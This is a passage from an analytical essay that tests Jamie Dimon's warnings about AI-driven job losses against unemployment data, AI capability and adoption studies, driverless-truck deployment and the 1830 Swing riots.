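Dimon's main defence is redeployment. In November 2025 he said, "We always redeploy." In February he told investors that the bank had "huge redeployment plans" for its own people and would have to expand them a little. "We have displaced people from AI," he said, adding that the bank had offered them other jobs. By July, The Next Web was reporting that most of the affected employees had received an offer, a weaker claim which implies that some people lost their jobs to AI and got no offer.

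These statements also leave out nearly all the information needed to judge the policy. Dimon didn't say how many people were displaced, or how many offers were made or accepted. He also didn't say what the new jobs were, what they paid, or how far away they were. A lower-paid job in another state would count as an offer, and someone who turned it down and resigned might be counted as attrition.

Piepszak wrote in her letter that the bank fills thousands of roles every year, "a large share through internal mobility", and that it would keep retraining and redeploying people as productivity rose. Her examples, however, are associate bankers who became market directors, and analysts and interns who went on to lead large businesses. These promotions show that people can build a career at JPMorgan Chase, but they have little to do with what happens to a 50-year-old payments clerk whose work is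 automated.

There is still some reason to believe Dimon. He made the claim repeatedly to investors, who had no particular wish to hear it and might have preferred the savings from dismissals. Redeployment is also often good business, since the bank already knows these employees and they know its systems. In 2025 the bank had jobs to move them into, because client-facing work was growing by 4%. A fair number of people plausibly moved from shrinking departments to growing ones, but we can't tell how many, or whether they were better or worse off afterwards.

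Growth makes the policy workable, though, and Dimon doesn't expect that growth to last in the same form. A bank that adds 60,000 people in five years can find a place for almost anyone it wants to keep. If it shrinks, as he guessed it would, it will have fewer vacancies as AI displaces more of its staff, and those who leave may find other banks shrinking too. Wall Street's largest banks together shed 15,000 jobs in one quarter of 2026 while reporting record profits, according to The Next Web.

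## What "too fast for society" means, and whether it is happening

As of December 2026, AI did not seem to be putting Americans out of work faster than they could find new jobs. Unemployment was 4.0%, and fewer people were becoming unemployed than a year earlier. The main exception may be people in their early twenties, whose job prospects have been worsening in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

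Any such answer depends on what "too fast" means, which Dimon did not say at Davos. He came closest in his April 2026 letter to shareholders, when he warned that AI deployment might "move faster than workforce adaptation". Data can test that version of the claim, but people use "the speed of AI" to mean at least four things:

- Capability: how quickly AI systems become able to do new kinds of work.
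- Deployment: how quickly employers put those systems to use.
- Displacement: how quickly people lose jobs because their employer no longer needs a person to do the work.
- Adjustment: how quickly those people get into new jobs.

AI moves too fast for society when people lose jobs to it faster than displaced people find new ones, and the number without work keeps growing. If a bank has a model that can reconcile accounts but doesn't use it, or uses it and keeps all its staff, or cuts staff who then find similar work within a month, AI has not moved too fast for anyone.

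### From lost jobs to unemployment

A simple formula connects displacement and adjustment:

*extra unemployment ≈ people displaced per month × average months to a new job*

Suppose AI displaces 100,000 people a month and each of them takes six months to find work. After one month 100,000 people are out of work, after two months 200,000, and after six months 600,000. From then on, 100,000 people find jobs each month while another 100,000 lose theirs, so the total stays at 600,000. By Little's law, that total equals the number of people displaced each month multiplied by the number of months they take to find work.

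The United States had 6.9 million unemployed people in November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) gives the unemployment rate as 4.03%. Together these figures imply a labour force (everyone working or looking for work) of about 171 million. An extra 600,000 unemployed people would raise the rate by about 0.35 percentage points, to about 4.4%.

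| Displaced per month | Months to a new job | Extra unemployed | Share of labour force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 | 600,000 | 0.35% |
| 100,000 | 12 | 1.2 million | 0.7% |
| 500,000 | 6 | 3 million | 1.8% |
| 500,000 | 12 | 6 million | 3.5% |

The last row is the dangerous one because the two numbers being multiplied are not independent. If five times as many people lose their jobs, they compete for the same vacancies and take longer to find work, especially if AI is also closing the jobs they would have moved into. Five times the displacement could then produce ten times the unemployment. If employers never hire displaced people as fast as others lose their jobs, the total keeps rising. This is the best argument for Dimon's view that the pace of job losses matters as well as their number.

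Six months is a reasonable guess for the job search. Unemployed Americans had been looking for an average of 28.1 weeks in November, or about six and a half months, up from 23.7 weeks a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). That average counts only the time people had searched so far, not the full time it takes to find a job. It also gives too much weight to long searches, because a monthly survey is more likely to catch them.

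We can also run the formula backwards to estimate how long unemployment lasts. In September, about 7.2 million people were unemployed, 2.1 million of them for less than five weeks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-12. Unemployed people by duration of unemployment* (2026). If roughly 2.1 million people become unemployed every five weeks, the average spell lasts about 17 weeks, or four months. But some spells end because people stop looking for work, and someone whose occupation is shrinking will probably take longer than average to find a job.

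The formula leaves out three kinds of harm. It counts people as adjusted as soon as they start any job, so a worker whose pay falls from $150,000 a year to $25,000 drops out of the total. It also misses people who stop looking for work, because the unemployment rate counts only people who want work and are searching for it. A 58-year-old clerk who gives up lowers the rate almost as much as one who finds a job. Finally, the formula covers only people who had a job and lost it. A graduate whom no bank will hire hasn't been displaced, and if she takes a job in a café, she isn't unemployed either.

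### Capability: very fast, on tasks a computer can check

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do. It gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to models and to skilled people, and times the people. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

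One estimate is that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, or a little more than a threefold increase each year, so the growth in capability has been accelerating.

The growth rate is more reliable than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value of a 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

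Models do worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in AI capabilities, apparently starting in 2024, but says in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that it may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check.

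Even a perfect measure of task length would not predict job losses. People often share METR's chart as if it predicted them, a habit that Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises. Many of a payments clerk's tasks take a few minutes, so if length were all that mattered, models could have done them long ago. The clerk may still have a job for reasons that going from 27-hour tasks to 54-hour tasks would not change: succeeding half the time is useless for payments, the model can't get into the bank's systems, or somebody has to answer for mistakes.

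### Deployment: wide but shallow

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys from 2024 and 2025 showing that the share of American workers who use generative AI has approached 50%. This is fast for a technology that reached most people at the end of 2022. But a figure for users can include people who have used it only once, for a small task such as shortening an email.

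*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a much more detailed survey from Denmark, conducted with the national statistics office. In late 2024, it covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They worked in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work, but only 7% did so daily. Where employers encouraged their use, provided a company chatbot and gave training, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily. In that group, 19% said they saved more than an hour a day.

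Some of the difference may arise because employers that promote chatbots also employ people who are keener on them. Still, everyone in Denmark had access to the same models, and use varied enormously between workplaces. This suggests that the speed of deployment depends heavily on employers' actions as well as the models' capabilities.

Time saved doesn't automatically eliminate jobs. Of the Danish chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. Some had new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. About 17% of users whose employers promoted chatbots reported new tasks, compared with 8% of those whose employers didn't.

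These answers are two years old and concern chatbots, not agents, which leave employees less to do. But PwC surveyed chief executives a year later and found that deployment was still limited.

### Displacement: young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, economists at Stanford University. They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 million to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do, then compare employment by age since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

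They found no widespread displacement. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the more exposed occupations therefore had 89 at the end and the others had 110. The study reports a 19% gap because 89 is 19% less than 110. In data to July 2025, the gap was 15%.

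About half of the 19% gap comes from growth elsewhere, so the figure does not mean that AI eliminated a fifth of young people's jobs in these occupations. Employers hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing more of them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and that drop was at least as large where exposure to AI was highest as where it was lowest. By the definition above, this is mostly not displacement, and the unemployment formula leaves it out.

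Two further results make AI a plausible cause. The study used data from Anthropic on whether people in each occupation use its model Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand over the task, with no similar pattern where they use AI for help. Older workers were mostly unaffected, and those over 40 did slightly better in occupations where AI helps. The study suggests that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a beginner has, while making experience more valuable.

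The gap also persists when they leave out technology companies, which had overhired during the pandemic, and when they allow for rising interest rates and remote work. It is much less secure against three other objections:

1. Exposed occupations employ more graduates. The most exposed fifth of occupations did about 18 percentage points worse than the least exposed fifth for young workers, but only about 9 points worse after an adjustment for the share of graduates. If something else has been hurting young graduates, such as poor teaching during the pandemic, the smaller figure is better. If AI hurts graduates *because* it knows what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.
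2. The decline began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic and had been falling back since mid-2020. But by November 2022 they had returned to about their earlier position, and they then kept falling for three more years, which a simple return to normal wouldn't explain.
3. National surveys show much less. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it could easily have been zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average employer, so young people may have found similar work at small firms that the sample misses.

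The third objection is probably the most damaging to any claim about the country as a whole. Payroll records are accurate and can show a change in one age group within months, but only at the firms in the sample. The authors call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused them. Other American research is mixed. A research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) mentions one study that links exposure to AI with rising employment up to 2024, and another that finds less hiring of young people but suggests that part of the trend may have begun before ChatGPT.

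### Firms that use AI against firms that don't

An occupation's exposure to AI doesn't show whether the firm that stopped hiring was using it. Humlum and Vestergaard could check this because they linked their survey responses to Danish government records of every worker's pay, hours and occupation.

The study compared how earnings and hours changed after chatbots arrived for workers who used them and similar workers who didn't. By December 2024, the effect on both was close to zero, and the data ruled out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and shed workers, including those early in their careers, at the same rate as workplaces that didn't.

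Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but the drop was no larger at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at others, which is hard to explain if chatbots were the cause.

The American and Danish studies may both be right. The Danish records stop in December 2024, before agents were common, and the American gap widened between July 2025 and June 2026. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't also misses any effect on both. If a law firm that doesn't use AI stops hiring juniors because it expects to use AI next year, or because it has lost clients to a rival that already does, its drop in hiring counts as evidence that AI made no difference. Even so, the Danish study is the better test of whether AI caused the decline up to 2024, and it found no sign that AI did.

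### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale University looks for displacement differently, by measuring changes in the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were eliminating clerical jobs on a large scale, for example, clerks would make up a smaller share of all workers. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that in 2025 the lab's researchers found general stability in this mix over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the acceleration began before AI was in wide use, according to beSpacific's summary, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*. The researchers also found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment.

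Little had changed by June 2026, when Kelly (2026) reported in *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* that the lab was comparing AI's effect with that of the early internet.

This method is good at detecting the collapse of whole occupations, the disaster people fear most, but poor at detecting the shift in workers' ages within occupations that the ADP data show. If accounting firms employ fewer 23-year-olds and correspondingly more 45-year-olds, the number of accountants and the mix of occupations stay the same. The method would also miss a slowdown that affected all occupations equally.

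### What employers say about layoffs

Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 55,000 layoffs in 2025 that employers attributed to AI, more than three-quarters of all the AI layoffs it had counted since 2023, Fore reports. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, about 135,000 of those came in the first ten months of 2026, or roughly 13,500 a month, three times the monthly rate in 2025.

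If laid-off workers took six months to find new jobs, 13,500 layoffs a month would add about 81,000 people to the unemployed, or 0.05% of the labour force, too few to notice in the national figures.

These are the only counts of job cuts attributed to AI, but they depend on employers giving the reason honestly. Some companies may use AI as an excuse, as two executives suggested at Davos, while others may not mention it for fear of bad publicity. The counts also leave out jobs that employers don't refill. They are better evidence of the trend in AI-related job cuts than of the total, and even the trend may partly reflect a fashion for mentioning AI.

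### Unemployment of 4.0% and stalled hiring

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add 90,000. The Labor Department also lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet the unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a percentage point to 4.0%.

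Some people saw the fall in unemployment as bad news. The rate fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 in the month, as Rainey (2026) points out in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Official figures showed that it had shrunk by a million in a year. This would matter a great deal for Dimon's warning if those million people were displaced workers who had stopped looking for work.

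The labour force probably didn't shrink. Berger, who writes a newsletter on the labour market, explains that the government adopts new population estimates every January without correcting the older figures, so a comparison across January can show a fall that never happened. An experimental official series that corrects them shows the labour force growing by 337,000 over the year, after growing by more than a million the year before. With so few extra people looking for work, it doesn't take many new jobs to keep unemployment from rising. The economy added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over the three months to November, and unemployment still edged down.

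The industries that lost jobs in November also don't fit the idea that AI is replacing office workers. Rainey lists losses of 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, 13,000 in transport and warehousing, and 12,000 in government. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by spending on AI.

Mass displacement would show up in the unemployment rate within a few months, but the rate can't rule out a smaller effect, including a slow start. A tenth of a percentage point is about 171,000 people. If displaced workers took six months to find new jobs, AI could displace 28,000 people every month and raise the rate by only that tenth of a point, which is no more than the rate moved in November alone.

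### Is adjustment getting slower?

Half of all unemployed people in November had been looking for work for at least 12.2 weeks, the highest median in five years, and 28% had been looking for 27 weeks or more. Berger calls this a false signal. Almost all of the past year's fall in unemployment was among people out of work for 14 weeks or less. With fewer short searches in the count, the average length rises even if nobody is taking longer to find a job.

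Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the number of people unemployed for less than five weeks fell from 2.4 million to 2.1 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed people by duration of unemployment, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* (2026). The number unemployed for 15 weeks or more stayed at 2.9 million. If fewer people are becoming unemployed, fewer should reach 15 weeks a few months later. That hasn't happened yet, so people who don't find work quickly may be finding it harder to get a job than before.

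AI doesn't seem to be the reason. The Yale researchers found that unemployment had not lengthened among people from highly exposed occupations, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. In Denmark, chatbot users were somewhat more likely than others to move into a new occupation, often one with better pay. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots give people access to expertise they lack. If so, AI may speed up adjustment as well as displacement, at least for people who use it before they need to change occupations.

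But the United States has become a bad place to lose a job, even with unemployment at 4.0%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022 across all ages and levels of exposure to AI. Unemployment can stay low in such an economy because few people lose their jobs, even if new ones are hard to find. If AI suddenly displaced many workers, they would be looking for jobs when employers were already hiring slowly. This supports Dimon's advice to prepare, even though such displacement hasn't happened.

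### Will institutions keep slowing AI down?

AI capability has been growing about tenfold a year, but employment in the most exposed occupations has still grown. One explanation is that organisations change slowly and will continue to. To eliminate a job, a firm has to connect the AI to its systems, decide who checks the output, rearrange the remaining work and persuade customers and regulators to accept the result. On this view, AI is at the same stage as computers were in 1987, when the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Humlum and Vestergaard note that the economist Daron Acemoglu predicts AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years.

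Dario Amodei has predicted that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. There are some good arguments that AI will break the pattern of earlier technologies. Workers have taken up chatbots faster than any earlier technology. Unlike a computer bought in 1987, AI can write the software that connects it to a firm's systems, and it can do some of the checking. New firms also have no existing jobs to reorganise, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention early evidence that start-ups built around AI employ fewer people and more senior ones. If Dimon is right about competition, older firms will have to do the same.

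So far the evidence favours the slower view, but much of it comes from chatbots that needed a person to operate them. The slow pace may also be misleading, because firms that have spent three years learning to use AI without cutting staff know which posts they could do without. A recession would give them a reason to cut many of those posts at once. A few months of rapid cuts would then follow years of slow change, and displaced people's chances of finding other work would depend on those months.

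By this formula, the economy is far from Amodei's prediction. An unemployment rate of 10% would mean about 10 million more people out of work. If each took six months to find a job, AI would have to displace 1.7 million people a month, more than 120 times the monthly number of layoffs that employers blamed on AI in 2026. If searches took a year, 850,000 a month would be enough. But AI layoffs roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, and if they kept tripling every year, they would reach 1.7 million a month around the end of 2030. Two years of data are too few for a reliable forecast, and announced layoffs are a poor measure of displacement. Still, on that path, displacement would look negligible in the national figures until about two years before it reached 1.7 million a month.

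## The truck-driver example and the prediction of civil unrest

Dimon was right about the number of truck drivers, but he overstated their pay. American employers had 2,062,040 drivers of heavy and tractor-trailer trucks in May 2025 and paid them an average of $59,710 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). His example, in which 2 million people's pay falls from $150,000 to $25,000, therefore exaggerates the loss. It also assumes a fleet of driverless trucks that barely exists. The best evidence on whether a real loss of this kind would bring civil unrest comes from the English countryside in 1830.

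### What drivers earn and what they would lose

The $150,000 in Dimon's example is two and a half times the average. The Bureau's figures exclude overtime pay and self-employed drivers, so some drivers take home much more than the average. But half of employed drivers earned less than $28.19 an hour, or about $58,600 for a full-time year, and few could work enough overtime to reach $150,000. Dimon seems never to have corrected the figure, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in February 2026 he was still worrying about drivers losing a six-figure income.

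His $25,000 is too low for a full-time job. It works out at about $12 an hour, while fast-food and counter workers average $15.46. A fast-food worker would earn $25,000 on about 31 hours a week, so the figure fits a driver who can find only part-time work. The Bureau's averages give a better idea of what a driver might lose:

| Next job | Average annual pay | Fall from a driver's average pay |
|---|---|---|
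| Light truck driver | $48,770 | 18% |
| Forklift or similar operator | $48,370 | 19% |
| Stocker or order filler | $39,540 | 34% |
| Fast-food or counter worker | $32,150 | 46% |

In Dimon's example, the driver's pay falls by 83%. Newcomers usually earn less than the average, so the real losses would be somewhat larger than those in the table, but still far smaller than 83%.

If 2 million drivers all became stockers, they would lose a total of about $40 billion a year, compared with $250 billion in Dimon's example. But they could not all become stockers. The United States has only 2.8 million stockers, and stores and warehouses would not add 2 million more jobs just because truck drivers needed work.

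### Driverless trucks in late 2026

Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in May 2025. A couple of weeks later, the truck maker Paccar asked for observers to return to the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Late in 2025, Aurora added a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso. By early 2026, it had a 1,000-mile route from Fort Worth to Phoenix and was running trucks under supervision between Dallas and Laredo, on the Mexican border, according to Aurora's *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call*.

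Transport Topics reports that Aurora had 25 trucks operating on 29 July 2026. A handful were tractors made by International, which Aurora runs with nobody behind the wheel. The company expected to have a couple of hundred trucks by the end of the year. If it reached 200, there would be one Aurora truck for every 10,000 human drivers.

Its rival Kodiak was further behind on highways. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported in September that Kodiak's trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run without the safety observer taking control, and that the company planned to remove the observer by the end of 2026. *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) reported that Kodiak was still approaching its driverless highway debut on 1 December. Texas was the main place where a motorist might meet a truck with no backup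 driver, as *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026) described in October.

The law is not the main obstacle to driverless trucks. Aurora (2026) told investors that most states permit them and that California recently began to, though companies must first test there with a driver aboard. Aurora and Kodiak received the first California permits in August. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, had sued days earlier to have the rules repealed.

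Money and manufacturing have slowed the technology more. Aurora took in $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $270 million. Its vehicles had driven 440,000 miles by June (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*), and the company reports no collisions caused by its system. American heavy trucks have a fatal crash once or twice in every 100 million miles, so Aurora's record is far too short to confirm Dimon's assumption that driverless trucks would save lives.

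Aurora's contractor, Roush, was due to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October. If each truck did the work of two drivers, because it doesn't have to stop to rest, that would replace 2,000 drivers a year. Replacing all of the roughly two million drivers would take about a thousand years at that rate, or ten years if production doubled every year.

Half of the jobs would then disappear in the tenth year. That year would require about 500,000 new driverless trucks, far more than factories are likely to build. Investor's Business Daily raised this objection to Dimon's example. Roush fits Aurora's equipment to tractors that another company has already built, so production is less limited than it would be if every driverless truck needed a new design and assembly line. Still, steady doubling can look harmless for eight years and then displace a very large number of people in the next two.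 Anyone who wants a phase-in would have to watch the growth rate as well as the number of trucks.

### The parts of the job that remain

Highway driving is the easiest part of a truck driver's work to automate. Drivers also navigate city streets, back into crowded loading docks, check the brakes and the load, and deal with breakdowns and impatient customers. TribLive reports that experts and unions have raised concerns about sudden severe weather, faulty technology and hacking. Aurora monitors its trips remotely and in some cases keeps an observer aboard.

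One way around the harder tasks is to automate only the long middle of the journey. A local driver takes the trailer to a depot beside the highway, a driverless truck hauls it to another depot hundreds of miles away, and a second local driver delivers it. In *Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States*, Mohan and Vaishnav (2022) used a national survey of freight shipments to estimate that this arrangement would affect up to 94% of long-haul drivers' hours if the trucks could run everywhere and in all weather. It would affect about 10% if they could run only in the southern states, where most companies were testing them. They also concluded that extra short-haul work was unlikely to make up for the lost long-haul hours, although the companies had said it would.

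Long-haul drivers are only some of the 2 million. In *Driverless?*, Viscelli (2018) estimated that about 294,000 long-distance jobs were most at risk, because many other drivers work locally or handle specialised loads. That estimate is eight years old and depends on a judgement about which jobs need a person. Viscelli expected new, lower-paid local driving jobs to appear as long-distance ones disappeared. A driver might therefore stay employed in the trade and still be much worse off.

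The early routes also displace fewer people than you might expect from the number of trucks. Trucking Dive reports that Fort Worth to El Paso is hard to staff and hard for one driver to finish in a day, and Paxton reports that trucking firms are finding it harder to hire. A driverless truck doesn't put anyone out of work if it does a job nobody wanted, though it may take away a firm's reason to raise wages.

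### Two million at once, or over ten years

Testing Dimon's example doesn't require his salary figures, because the case for phasing in AI depends mainly on how many people are looking for work at once. The table uses Little's law (people displaced per month times months to a new job) to compare the number of job seekers after a sudden loss of jobs with the number when the same loss is spread evenly over ten years.

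| Case | Displaced per month | Months to a new job | Most people out of work at once | Rise in unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 2 million, in the first month | Any | 2 million | 1.2 points |
| Over ten years | 16,700 | 6 | 100,000 | 0.06 points |
| Over ten years, slower search | 16,700 | 12 | 200,000 | 0.12 points |

In the sudden case, unemployment would rise from 4.0% to about 5.2%. That would be a serious shock, though smaller than an ordinary recession. In the phased case, the rise would be too small to notice in the monthly figures.

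But this comparison overstates the benefit of a phase-in. If each driver takes six months to find work, 2 million drivers spend a total of 12 million months out of work whether they lose their jobs together or over a decade. Spreading out the job losses helps drivers only if it also shortens their searches, improves their next jobs or saves some of them from dismissal.

Spreading out the job losses probably does shorten the search for work. If employers can hire at most 100,000 displaced drivers a month and 2 million lose their jobs at once, the last of them waits 20 months and the average wait is ten. If 16,700 lose their jobs each month instead, employers can hire them all without a wait. The 100,000 figure is only illustrative, but there must be some such limit, and the more sharply job losses exceed it, the longer people wait.

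A phase-in would also reduce the number of dismissals, because many drivers leave anyway. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* projects an average of about 241,200 openings a year from 2022 to 2032, while employment in the occupation grows by only 4% over the decade. Nearly all those openings therefore arise because drivers retire or change occupation, which implies that about 11% of drivers leave each year.

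If trucking firms stopped hiring drivers and cut 200,000 jobs a year, voluntary departures would cover almost all the cuts for the first two years. After that, fewer drivers would leave each year because fewer would remain. Over the ten years, about 1.2 million would leave voluntarily and firms would dismiss about 800,000, more than half of them in the last three years. Dismissals could be higher, since the people who stay longest in a shrinking occupation probably have the fewest alternatives, or lower if younger drivers expected the cuts and left early.

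Dimon's point is sound, although his numbers are bad. A technology can be worth having and still do much more damage if it arrives in one year than in ten. The same would be true for 300,000 drivers earning $60,000, or for call-centre workers. However, a sudden loss of trucking jobs is very unlikely in late 2026.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Dimon went on to link job losses to unrest. The economists Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested that link in *Rage against the Machines*, using the Swing riots, the largest wave of unrest in English history. The riots were named after "Captain Swing", the imaginary leader whose signature appeared on threatening letters to farmers.

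Threshing, which separates grain from its husk, provided up to half of English farm labourers' winter income. They did it by hand with a flail. Horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-powered ones about ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and the disorder spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of that year. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

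Caprettini and Voth located threshing machines by searching 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them, such as notices of farms for sale, and added machines listed in official surveys of agriculture. Across 9,674 parishes, the chance of a riot was 26.1% in those with a known threshing machine and 13.6% in the rest.

This difference does not prove that machines caused riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers were already angry, which would hide some of the effect. Parishes with machines may also have differed in other ways that made riots more likely. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which affected where farmers used machines but had no obvious connection with anger. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and heavy clay soil in Britain is bad for wheat. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes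 with no heavy soil, and far fewer riots in 1830.

For this method to work, soil must affect riots only through the machines. Caprettini and Voth offer good evidence that it did. Before 1830, parishes with heavy and light soil had similar levels of unrest, population density, spending on poor relief and shares of land under cereals. One doubt remains, because the 1830 harvest was also poor, and a bad year for wheat might have hurt labourers in wheat-growing parishes even without the machines.

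By this method, each additional machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. The newspapers missed many machines, which helps explain why the larger estimate looks implausibly high for a single machine. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had an advertisement that mentioned one. If each machine in the data represents about nine real ones, the estimate falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine. This correction is crude, but the result is more plausible and still large.

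The effect of the machines also depended on what other options labourers had. In parishes close to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in parishes further away, presumably because people could leave for the town. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers once kept a cow or some sheep, leaving them only their wages. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups of parishes.

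Other things mattered as well. Riots were more common in densely populated parishes, perhaps because it was easier to gather a crowd there, and in parishes near the village where the riots began. News of revolutions in France and Belgium had also arrived that summer. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), which stresses that the riots were never only about technology, Voth compares the outbreak to a wildfire.

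These findings support Dimon's main point that replacing workers with machines can cause riots. Riots are more likely when, as in his example, the workers have no better jobs to move to.

The history gives less support to his remedy. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, and it spread slowly until about 1810 and faster after that. By Dimon's standard, England had phased the machine in over more than 40 years when the riots broke out in 1830. Caprettini and Voth describe the job losses as rapid, which may be true of each parish, where a single machine could remove much of the winter's work in one season. Likewise, if driverless trucks spread nationally over ten years but reached one region at a time, each region could still lose jobs suddenly.

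Truck drivers also make up a much smaller share of the workforce than the farm labourers of 1830 did. In the average parish, 38% of workers were in agriculture, and threshing was the main winter work, whereas heavy-truck drivers are about 1.3% of American employees. American drivers can vote, join a union and go to court instead of rioting, while the labourers could not vote, had little legal power to bargain, and could be hanged for burning a barn.

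### Robots, imports and votes

Recent job losses have had clearer effects on elections than on public order. In *Political Machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared American local labour markets where employers had installed many industrial robots with those where they had installed few. They found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher where exposure to robots was greater, after allowing for import competition and other explanations. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had not grown in the years just before the election.

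The general finding is more secure than the estimate for those three states. Trump won each by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that moved a few votes could have decided them. The comparison is between places, so it doesn't show that the people who lost work to a robot were the ones who changed their votes. Their neighbours may have changed theirs in response to the town's decline.

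In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues did similar work on imports, mostly from China, using elections from 2000 to 2016. People in places whose industries faced more import competition watched more Fox News, gave more to ideologically extreme candidates and became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. Exposed majority-white counties became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while exposed majority-minority counties became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Autor and colleagues call their evidence strong but not definitive.

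This period is the closest real example of Dimon's phased case. American manufacturing lost almost 6 million jobs between 2000 and 2010 because of imports, automation and recession. That is about three times the number in his example, spread over a decade, as he might have wanted. Factory workers did not riot, but the losses fell heavily on particular towns. Politics in those towns became more extreme, and many had not recovered years later. A phase-in can therefore prevent riots and still leave a great deal of harm and resentment.

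These votes are not the civil unrest Dimon predicted. Elections are an alternative to unrest in a democracy, and if angry voters get help or protection through them, job losses may be less likely to end in violence.

### Protests over AI in 2025 and 2026

In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans surveyed were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Such concern does not necessarily lead to action. In *No Rage Against the Machines*, Zhang (2019) tested whether it changes people's politics in three survey experiments with American workers. Reading about automation convinced the workers that it threatened jobs, but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

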